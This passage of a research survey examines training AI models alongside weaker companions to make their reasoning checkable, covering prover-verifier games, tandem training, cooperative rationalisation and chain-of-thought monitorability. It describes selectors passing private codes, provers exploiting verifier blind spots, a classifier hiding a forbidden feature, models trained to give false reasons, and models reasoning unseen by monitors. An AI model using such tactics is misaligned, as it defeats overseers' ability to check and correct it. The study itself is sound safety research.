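| Strong matching penalty, Qwen3 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 5.4 | The capable model |

The Qwen3 tandem result shows that a method can change the capable model's weights and written reasoning with little loss of accuracy. It is unknown whether the method also changed the model's strategy. Preserving accuracy is only worthwhile if the text becomes more legible, since a method that did nothing would preserve accuracy too. Of the results in the table, only the one for GPT-4 models includes tests on human readers.

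Some changes that make the text easier to read need no companion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. Without this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The reward kept the mixing under control and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower. It addresses only the choice of language.

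### Is illegibility part of the capability?

If a model is good at a task because it uses steps that people can't follow, training it to avoid those steps must make it worse at the task. Jiao and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that illegibility is "tied to the capability itself". Part of their evidence comes from *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions of it after reinforcement learning.

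The base model and the trained model made nearly the same prediction for the next token at over 98% of positions in a solution when the training method was SimpleRL, and at over 83% when it was DAPO, a less restricted method. To see how much the remaining positions mattered, Meng and colleagues had one model write each solution but let the other choose the token wherever their predictions differed strongly. The results below are for the AIME 2024 competition problems and count only swaps that changed the token.

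| Training method | Writer | Tokens swapped per solution | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9 | 8.2 | Over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5.0 | 25.5 | Under 8.3 |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8 | 8.2 | Over 44 |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1 | 44.8 | Under 8.5 |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model the whole benefit of SimpleRL training, or to remove that benefit from the trained model. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain was spread over many small decisions.

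This is strong evidence that the gain depends on the places where the trained model departs from the base model, but weak evidence that it depends on illegible text, because the study measured how the two models' predictions differed, not whether anyone could follow the result. The tokens that the base model substituted were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often accept either choice. Even where the models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL, so the trained model was mostly choosing better among tokens the base model already ranked highly.

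The swaps test the ability to find a good next step, but legibility depends on the ability to follow a step that is already written. A weaker model may rarely choose the right step itself and still understand it when reading it.

The same results may explain why a strong matching penalty lowers accuracy so much, since the penalty is largest at the positions that produce the gain. A developer who uses such a penalty to make a model legible gives up accuracy for similarity to the weaker model, which a human reader may not need.

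One finding is that replacing tokens with others that seemed equivalent to a reader led the model towards worse solutions. If a model is this sensitive to its own wording, making it write more clearly as it works could lower its accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. That would be a reason to let it solve the problem first and explain the solution afterwards, as the solver and translator do.

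Comparisons between models don't show a fixed trade-off either. Roytburg and colleagues found only a weak tendency for more accurate models to write reasoning that was less useful to weak ones, and the models they compared also differed in many other ways. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked models' capability and monitorability during training, where monitorability means how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Training the smaller model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but much less capable, so particular training methods can still produce a trade-off.

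Capability can also come from longer reasoning instead of a larger model. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models with the same reinforcement learning but pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". A larger model may be harder to monitor because it can do more of its thinking internally for each word it writes. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model didn't fit the trend well.

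These results suggest that much of the measured loss in accuracy came from how researchers trained their models, especially from using the same text both to find the answer and to prove it. The results come mostly from mathematics, where clear solutions usually exist, so they are weaker evidence about tasks such as the puzzle games for which GPT-6 Astra invented its shorthand. Researchers could test that case by replacing the shorthand with plain sentences while the model plays, and allowing it more text because plain sentences are longer. If its performance still dropped, the shorthand would be helping the model in a way that plain language could not.

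A small loss of accuracy may also have a less welcome explanation, which is that the written steps matter little to the answer. A model can then make them clearer without losing accuracy. The bracketed calculations that the senior model in West and colleagues' study stopped using are a likely example.

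## How can the capable model satisfy its companion without becoming checkable?

A joint objective rewards whatever satisfies the companion, even if people can't check it. The capable model might share a private code with its companion, exploit its errors, keep it from taking part, or give up on problems that the companion can't handle. Researchers have seen some of these failures in experiments and have only argued that others could happen. Their evidence comes from what the models produce, such as selected words, teaching examples and written solutions, and not from inside the capable model.

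### A code in the choice of words

Cooperative rationalisation is an older method for showing the reasons behind a text classifier's labels. One network, the selector, reads a whole text and picks out a few words. A second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those words alone, so they are meant to be the reason for it. Both networks are trained to make the prediction accurate. Here the selector is the capable model and the predictor is its companion.

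*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail. Suppose the selector picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position, even if the word is "the". But to choose the position, the selector must already have classified the review using the full text, so the selected word only passes on the result.

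Selectors do learn codes like this. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports them in most cases, usually based on position. The selector would choose the first sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other. The researchers therefore rejected any saved version of the model that selected from clearly different positions for the two classes. This check catches codes based on position but not those based on, say, punctuation.

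Yu, Chang and colleagues studied reviews that rated a beer's appearance, in which people had marked the sentences about appearance. They let the selector keep about 10% of the words. In one version, a separate classifier read the full review and passed its predicted label to the selector, which made a code easier to learn. They also tested both versions with an opponent, a third network trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out.

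| Selector | Predictor's accuracy (%) | Selected words that people had marked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| Basic, with opponent | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| Given the predicted label, with opponent | 86.16 | 85.67 |

A classifier that read whole reviews scored 87.59%, so the selector with the label lost almost no accuracy, even though its selections became much less relevant. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no". With the opponent, it picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

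The opponent works because a selector that uses a code leaves the informative words for the opponent to read. In the theoretical version, the selector pays a penalty unless the opponent's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. If the margin is 0.5, the predictor's loss is 0.2 and the opponent's is 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. If the opponent's loss rises to 0.8, the penalty disappears. To avoid the penalty, the selector therefore has to select the informative words as well.

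Yu, Chang and colleagues also showed people only the words the selector had left out and asked them to guess whether the review was positive. They guessed correctly 63.5% of the time with the basic selector and 58.0% with the full method; chance would be 50%. So the full method left fewer clues for human readers too, although the two methods differ in both the opponent and the predicted label.

### Codes that need no flaw in the data

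A private code can develop even without a misleading feature in the training data like the one in the coloured digits earlier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that full stops can come to mean "positive" even when they are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the selector tends to pick them from positive reviews, the predictor learns the association, and the selector is then rewarded for strengthening it.

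To show how little the selected words need to mean, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without regard to its label. A new predictor trained on these words reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% when given the same words, so they contained little real information about the reviewer's opinion. Liu and colleagues conclude that the new predictor relied on meaningless patterns. But it did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen, so it may have memorised individual reviews instead of learning a code that works in general.

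Their remedy adds an attacker, which selects words from negative reviews that will make the predictor answer "positive", and words from positive reviews that will make it answer "negative". If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections, so it stops treating a full stop as a sign of "positive".

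On reviews of hotel service, the ordinary pair of networks predicted 97.5% of labels correctly, but its selections scored only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked. Training with the attacker raised the overlap to 47.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 97.0%, so accuracy was almost no guide to whether the selections made sense. On beer reviews, the attacker's success rate also fell to around 50%, about chance. But the predictor had trained against that same kind of attacker, and a different one might do better. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, but the overlap improved in all nine beer-review comparisons with the ordinary pair.

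The problem persists with pretrained language models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which these models produced poor selections, and proposes another remedy.

### What an adversary can guarantee

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an adversary to quantify how informative the selections are. Merlin selects part of an image to help the classifier, Arthur, find the right class, while Morgana selects part of an image to make Arthur choose the wrong one. The names come from interactive proofs. Arthur isn't told who made the selection and may answer "don't know".

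One example uses pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both. Merlin and Arthur could agree that a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana can exploit this by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send a piece of the boat.

The guarantee uses two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. Let a be the highest rate, in either class, at which Merlin fails to get the right answer, and b the highest rate at which Morgana gets a wrong one. Take an image at random and the feature that Merlin selects from it. The precision is the probability that another image containing the same feature belongs to the same class. For classes of equal size,

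precision ≥ 1 − a − k·b / (1 − a + k·b)

The factor k is larger if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding features, or if features cluster unevenly between the classes. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.02, the guaranteed minimum precision is 93% if k is 1 but only 78% if k is 10. Nobody can yet confirm that k is small for a real dataset. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming a small k. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only simple images.

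Uneven clustering can also defeat the opponent that Yu, Chang and colleagues used. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine 14 pictures in two classes. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish and the seventh shows six fruits. In the second, six pictures each show one of those fruits and the seventh shows all six fish. The selector sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Each fish appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class by itself. But when the selector removes the only object in a picture, nothing is left for the opponent to use, so it can exploit the code only in the two crowded pictures.

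Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether Merlin, the selector, could hide a forbidden reason. They trained a system on census data to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one column of a person's record and was penalized for showing the sex column.

| Weight on resisting Morgana | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin shows sex, and the system discriminates |
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin shows education for men and working hours for women |
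| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin shows sex despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides sex, and accuracy falls to 45% |

In the second row, an auditor reading the selections would see only education and working hours, two plausible grounds for a hiring decision, but Merlin's choice of column revealed the person's sex. Once Arthur had to resist Morgana, the system could either discriminate openly or stop discriminating.

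The researchers had first removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. If those columns stay in, Merlin can use them to convey sex, and Morgana can't prevent it because the correlation is real. The adversary rules out codes the two models invent, but not misleading features already in the data. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from raw features to encoded concepts, and the guarantees it adopts were for two-class problems.

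Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a separate Morgana to test a commercial classifier. The audit would be reliable only if the auditor's Morgana were about as powerful as the company's Merlin, which may be hard to arrange when the capable model is the most advanced one available.

### Training together or in turn

An adversary is one way to break up a private code. Another is to stop the companion from helping to create it. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a teacher network to convey a concept to a student network by choosing examples. They compared two procedures:

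- In joint training, both networks adjust together until the student identifies the concept.
- In training by turns, the student first learns from random examples of each concept. The researchers then freeze it and train the teacher to choose examples for it.

When a teacher and student are trained together, the teacher's examples don't have to resemble the concept. The teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog", as long as the student learned to read it that way. A student that has already learned from ordinary examples wouldn't take the giraffe to mean "dog", so the teacher has to choose examples that resemble the concept.

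One task was to convey a rectangle by showing two points. The student learned under both procedures, but only the teacher trained in alternation with the student picked points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to. The jointly trained teacher's points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

In another task, concepts such as "red" applied to shapes that varied in size, colour, outline and border. The intuitive strategy is to show two shapes that share only the required property, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The teacher trained by turns did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection, and the jointly trained teacher never did it. In a task with categories of animals, the teacher trained by turns used the intuitive strategy every time, and the jointly trained teacher used it at most 20% of the time.

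The teacher's whole task is to choose examples, so this is a change in what it does and not only in how it words an answer. The chess engines' choice of different moves was a similar change. But the researchers decided which strategy counted as intuitive, and they didn't look at how the teacher chose its examples.

They also tested the examples on people. With shapes, 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random ones. In a harder task about line lengths that clustered around two values, the teacher's examples raised the share of concepts that people learned from 8% to 18%. Many seemed to expect one cluster, not two, so they misread examples that suited the student network. The human tests show that examples chosen for a frozen student beat random ones, but no group saw the jointly trained teacher's examples,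 so the tests don't show how much worse a private code would have been.

Training the student on random examples before training both networks together was no better than joint training from the start. This suggests that a sensible starting point was not enough and the student had to stay fixed while the teacher learned. Further rounds of alternating training didn't make the examples more intuitive than a single round did.

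### Raising the verifier's score

A frozen companion can't learn a code, but its mistakes don't change, so the capable model can find them. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and only 2% of the wrong ones that a prover currently writes. If the prover is right 60% of the time, almost 99% of the accepted solutions are correct. Now suppose that some rare kind of wrong solution gets past the verifier 99% of the time. A prover trained only to be accepted would get more solutions accepted by always writing that kind than by always being right. The verifier would then accept 99% of its solutions, and none of them would be correct.

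Alongside their main prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues ran an experiment that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. With larger verifiers, the prover's accuracy rose higher before it collapsed.

The researchers then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of the collapse and added them to the next verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to find a new weakness in each later round, though a verifier with 0.1% of the prover's computing power sometimes got worse. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's computing power benefited most. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer cause a collapse within 8,000 training steps.

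The repair was only partial. When Kirchner and colleagues tested these verifiers against provers trained on other rewards, including sneaky ones, the verifiers were more robust in some cases but not in others. They seem to have learned mainly about the kinds of mistake their own opponents had made. They got better at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones, but the flawed pilot study described earlier found no clear gain for human readers.

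The repair also depends on known answers. Researchers could see the collapse only because they could grade the prover's solutions, and they needed those grades to retrain the verifier. Without known answers, they couldn't tell from a rising score whether the solutions were improving or the verifier was failing. The problem would be worse with human judges, who can't be reset to an earlier state and retrained on thousands of labeled deceptions.

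The main game prevents the worst outcome by also rewarding correctness, but the helpful prover can still raise its score on correct solutions by using wording that the verifier scores highly, whether or not it helps a reader. Jiao and colleagues also cite findings that language models can come to reason in ways that monitors fail to detect.

### Keeping the companion from taking over

In tandem training, the senior gains little by fooling the junior, because the pair earns a reward only if the final answer is right. But the senior can gain by keeping the junior from taking part. As the senior gets stronger, each handoff to the junior lowers the pair's chance of a reward by more, so the senior has more reason to avoid anything that leads to a handoff.

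Suppose a coin flip at the end of every sentence decides which model writes the next one. Over a long solution, each model writes about half the sentences. If all the sentences are 20 words long, each model contributes about half the text. If the senior's sentences grow to 180 words while the junior's stay at 20, the senior contributes about 90%. If the senior stops ending sentences, it keeps its turn once it has one. Jiao and colleagues point out that training would then turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning, with the junior contributing almost nothing. Switching models at the end of each paragraph has the same weakness.

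Word-level turns are harder to escape because every new word brings another coin flip, and the senior can't avoid these flips without giving up ordinary prose. A senior that replaced words with formulas could still get somewhat longer turns, even with the extra coin flips inside long formulas.

Researchers could test this argument about incentives by training one senior with sentence-level turns and another with word-level turns, then tracking the length of their sentences and the share of the text that each senior writes. Paragraph-level turns are safe for testing finished models, because the senior is no longer learning and can't adapt its paragraphs to the schedule.

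Random timing matters as well as unit size. West and colleagues say it keeps the senior from learning tricks. If the junior took over after every tenth word, for instance, the senior could learn to arrange its solution so that it wrote the difficult steps itself.

Even a handoff the capable model can't prevent may achieve little. Under the transfer reward, for example, a generator could state its answer early for the receiver to copy.

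### Retreating to problems the companion can handle

A capable model can also become a good partner by getting worse at whatever its partner can't do. Reinforcement learning could cause this without any deception. Suppose a senior solves a hard problem half the time alone, but the pair solves it only 2% of the time because the junior keeps losing track of the reasoning. In eight attempts, the pair has an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of failing every time, compared with 0.4% for the senior alone. The algorithm that Jiao and colleagues use compares attempts at the same problem, so eight failures provide no signal about how to solve it. Most of the training signal would therefore come from problems that the junior can already manage.

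The first language-model experiments show something similar. West and colleagues paired two copies of a model, prompted in different languages. When the senior started out more accurate than the junior, its accuracy tended to fall, though never below the junior's. A senior that started out less accurate caught up. The earlier control, which had no junior, showed that the junior can't be the only cause.

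Later results are more reassuring. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, the tandem senior's lead under handoffs was largest on the AIME competition problems, at 6.6 percentage points with eight attempts per problem. If tandem training helped only with easy problems, that lead should have shrunk on hard ones. However, the junior was a fairly capable model, and a weaker one could fail so often that hard problems dropped out of the training signal.

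Verifiers can also give up on part of a task. When Wäldchen and colleagues allowed only a few pixels of each digit, their verifier, Arthur, tended to neglect one of the two classes while staying accurate on the other. Their bound uses the worse of the two classes, so it revealed this problem, which overall accuracy would have partly hidden. Tandem experiments could do something similar by reporting handoff results separately for problems the junior can solve alone and problems it can't.

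Lower accuracy isn't always a failure. In the census experiment, accuracy fell to 45% because the system stopped discriminating once it could no longer do so in secret. If a model has no checkable way to solve a problem, declining to answer may be the right result. Developers need to know whether the model has become legible on hard problems or has stopped solving them.

### Frozen, retrained and varied companions

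A frozen companion protects against private codes because it can't learn new meanings for the capable model's messages. This is the main lesson of the teaching experiments, and West and colleagues warn that private codes could emerge if both the senior and the junior learned. But the capable model can adapt to a frozen companion's habits. The chess engines did this with their partners, and worked badly with an unfamiliar partner of similar strength. When the reward is the companion's own score, the capable model can also exploit the frozen companion's errors.

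Retraining can fix those errors or make them worse, depending on what the companion learns from. In cooperative rationalisation, the predictor keeps learning from a selector trained to help it succeed, so it learns to read the selector's code. Kirchner and colleagues instead train their verifiers on solutions labelled right or wrong, including deliberate attempts to mislead them. Each round also starts from the original weights, so a convention from the previous round can survive only through the training examples. This seems the better design where answers are known, but the verifier always trains against a previous opponent rather than the one it will face next.

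A varied set of companions could in principle limit both problems, since a code or a trick would have to work on all of them. Suppose three verifiers each accept a certain kind of wrong solution 10% of the time. All three would accept it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but up to one time in ten if they shared the same blind spot. Language models trained on similar text probably share many blind spots, so three versions of one model would add much less protection than three companions that fail in different ways.

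West and colleagues propose a pool of juniors that differ in ability, style, language and use of tools. An algorithm would favor juniors that expose the senior's failures and gradually retire those the senior had mastered. Jiao and colleagues also suggest juniors that match particular levels of human skill. Chess has such models, but Jiao and colleagues say that language models don't yet have equally well-calibrated stand-ins for people. Both groups leave the pool to future work. A trial should keep some companions out of training, because success with an unfamiliar companion is much harder to explain by a private code or by a weakness that the capable model has learned to exploit.

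## Does a legible account show how the model reached its answer?

Even if a companion accepts only correct solutions, its approval doesn't show how the capable model found them. A checkable solution may therefore not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The evidence on faithfulness comes from both the outputs and the internals of models, but none of these models had trained with a companion.

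### When a checkable solution is enough

A reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. If each line follows from the lines before it, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the result or used a method that the proof doesn't show. Kim and Lee's translator relies on this, since it may reach the solver's answer by different steps.

A model's explanation of a judgement can be accurate and sensible without showing how the model reached it. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is low for the size of the loan. An auditor can confirm both figures and agree that they are a sensible reason, but can't tell from the explanation whether the model used them or the applicant's postcode. If it used the postcode, it will also reject people from the same area who have high incomes, which the auditor couldn't predict from the explanation.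 Similarly, a reader may be able to confirm that each step of a plan is feasible, but usually can't confirm that there was no better plan or that the model chose this one for the purpose it gave.

Much technical work can be only partly verified. Tests can confirm that a program handles the inputs they include, but for other inputs a reviewer depends partly on the reasons given for the design. A faithful account matters most when nobody can verify the answer, or when people need to know what the model will do in other cases.

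### Steps that read as important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell from written reasoning which steps affected the answer. They measure a step's importance by its advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability just after the step. Each estimate comes from having the model finish the solution 50 times from that point. In one geometry solution, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first check left the probability unchanged. The second uncovered a sign error in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage (Q − V) of 0.42.

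The researchers counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps qualified in solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its extended thinking mode off. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone struggled to identify them. Training the judges helped, but mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better judges ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8–16% in correct ones. Random selection would have achieved about 2%, and measurement noise limited the achievable rate to just over 60% for wrong solutions and 72% for correct ones.

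Part of this gap may arise because the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The judges were also language models, and people might do better or worse. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found a similar weakness in a judge that saw a coding agent's whole record. Of the judge's top choices, 90% were steps that used or revealed a file from the known correct fix, although only 41% of all steps did so. The paper concludes that the judge's choices were "neither random nor causally faithful".

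A model may need a step even if the step has a low advantage. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes out the working. Its chance of success is near 100% before and after the multiplication, so the step's advantage is about zero, but the answer still depends on it. Bachmann and colleagues give the same warning about their very similar measure.

Du and colleagues found that turning on the thinking mode raised the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began its response. But they estimated the chance of success by letting the model write the rest of the solution, so a high estimate at the start shows only that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write out a solution. This weakens their conclusion, because the model might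 still need the writing to reach the answer.

Deleting a step to test its effect has its own drawback, because the model then continues from a text unlike any it would produce. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends having the model produce the step again instead. It also warns that a step with almost no direct effect on a decision can still have a large indirect effect by changing a later step.

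The most worrying result is for moral judgements, which have no proof that a reader could check instead of the model's reasoning. Du and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model 100 accounts of everyday conduct in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When the prompt hinted that the writer was not in the wrong, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. The model still wrote out its deliberations, but only 15% of responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning one that moved the verdict, compared with 58% without the hint.

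### Models trained to give the wrong reasons

Researchers seldom know the rule a model really uses, so they can't easily tell whether its account is faithful. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, solved this problem by training the rule into the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. Each copy learned its own decision tree that used one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the tree might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk.

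A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to add the true reason after each decision. The remaining third learned to add a reason from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. In the safety scenario, a model in this last group might cite the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request. Zhong and colleagues kept only models with more than 95% accuracy, so those that learned to give false reasons could still follow their real rule.

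Training can therefore teach a model to give a readable account unrelated to its decisions. In these models, though, the reason came after the decision and could not have influenced it. In prover-verifier and tandem training, the text comes before the answer, so it may be part of the computation that produces the answer.

Zhong and colleagues then tested how well an auditor could recover the rule. The auditor, a pair of language models, saw a model's decisions in ten random cases, worked out a rule, and used it to predict the decisions in 90 others. In some trials it also saw the model's stated reasons, or the output of one tool for reading the model's internals.

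When the reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the reasons were false or missing, only gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly a small change to each field would affect the decision, helped reliably. They raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Tools that translate internal activity into likely next words, split it into separate features, or trace circuits did not reliably help. An automated search that ran 78 experiments improved only modestly on the gradient methods.

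Most of the tools seem to have failed because they detected what the model represented rather than what it used. Their scores mainly reflected which field was being tested and its value, whether or not that field affected the decision.

The auditor's task was harder in one way than a real audit would be, because it couldn't choose its cases. An auditor that could change one field at a time would be able to infer much more about the rule from the answers alone. The "true" reasons are faithful only in a limited sense. They name the fields and thresholds that determine the decision, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models use an explicit tree to compute their decisions.

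### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Pando's truthful models needed training examples that stated the real rule. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them and instead rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output, as measured by mutual information. If a model would give each of two answers half the time, and its reasoning settles which one it gives, the reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer. It carries none if the question alone already settles the answer, however sensible the reasoning sounds.

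The method uses no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to exploit. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the method made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

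This reward concerns a model's reasoning and answer on the same question. In a stricter test, a reader would use the explanation of one case to predict the model's answer in a changed one. A model that relied on colour to classify the tinted digits, but explained its answers by the closed loop, would fail this test on a green zero, because the reader would predict "zero" and the model would answer by colour.

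A developer could turn this test into a joint objective, with the reader as the companion. The capable model could earn the reward by giving a more accurate account, or by making its decisions simpler to describe, which would change its behaviour as well as its wording. As with tree regularisation, though, the reward couldn't distinguish between models that compute the same answers in different ways.

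### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A written account can be complete only if the model does its important reasoning in writing, and the newest models need to do this less often. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

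凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) makes a separate estimate from 31 benchmarks in mathematics, puzzles, coding and other subjects. It suggests that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes. The Astra estimate is rough because the model had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks. A direct fit gave two and a half hours, but the figure fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

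Without written working, Astra correctly answered 97% of the questions on GSM1k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems much like those used in the prover-verifier and early tandem experiments. In a repeat of those experiments, a model like Astra could solve nearly every problem internally and write whatever steps the training with its companion rewarded.

Text can help a model even when it is unrelated to the problem. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points from 77%, because the extra tokens gave the model room for more computation. Written steps could help in the same way, so an answer can depend on the presence of the steps without depending on their content.

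Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. When AISI told models to leave particular content out of it, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI explicitly told the models what to omit, these tests don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining improves their text prediction, and also with some changes in architecture. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, whereas earlier OpenAI tests found that this control fell quickly with more post-training. Wang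 and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives further evidence on text prediction. Better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to avoid this effect by accident.

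Companion training is therefore most likely to change a model's strategy on problems too long to solve internally, where the model still has to do part of its computation in the text. As models become more capable, fewer problems require this.

### What tests of internal activity can establish

If the text doesn't show which strategy a model used, researchers have to examine its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from that activity, such as a digit's colour. If it works on new examples, the network represents the quantity but may not use it. A network that classifies digits by shape could still represent their colour, so a probe for colour wouldn't distinguish it from a network that relies on colour. A complicated probe might compute the quantity rather than read it from the activity, so researchers usually prefer simple ones.

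Other tools read out concepts without training a separate probe for each. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens. The original estimates how a layer's activity affects the model's later output, on average across many positions in many texts, and uses this to list the concepts that the layer represents. The new version divides the activity into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate quantities that models used in their reasoning, but Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. A list of concepts could suggest which strategy a model is using, for example if it includes an intermediate result that only one strategy needs, but it doesn't prove that the answer depends on that result.

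Measures of representation similarity are even less specific. GPT-2 and its distilled student scored as highly similar even though the student had lost the ability to do one of the tasks.

Causal interventions directly test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) used them on questions that require a model to chain together several facts. The researchers replaced the internal activity at a written step with activity representing a different fact, then checked whether the answer changed to the one that fact implied. It did in 78% of 851 trials with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Changing the underlying fact itself produced the implied answer in 83%, roughly the most the method could achieve, while changes at random positions did so in about 9% to 13%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the best result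 in the middle layers was 55%.

The larger model mostly used the steps it wrote, but a test based only on behaviour overstated how much, by 20 percentage points on questions with two links and by 7 points on questions with six. The error was largest on the questions where the model performed best. Behavioural tests on easy problems may therefore also overstate how much a companion-trained model depends on its written steps.

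An intervention tests only the places and quantities that researchers thought to change. If a network computes something twice, changing one copy may have no effect even though the network uses both. Activity copied from a different problem can also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, so researchers need controls such as the random positions in that study.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit in such a network has only a few connections, so the researchers could trace the complete circuit for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. In preliminary work, they also linked a sparse model to an ordinary dense one by training maps between the two models' layers. Researchers can then change a readable unit in the sparse model, make the corresponding change in the dense model, and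 test the match by its effect on the dense model's answer.

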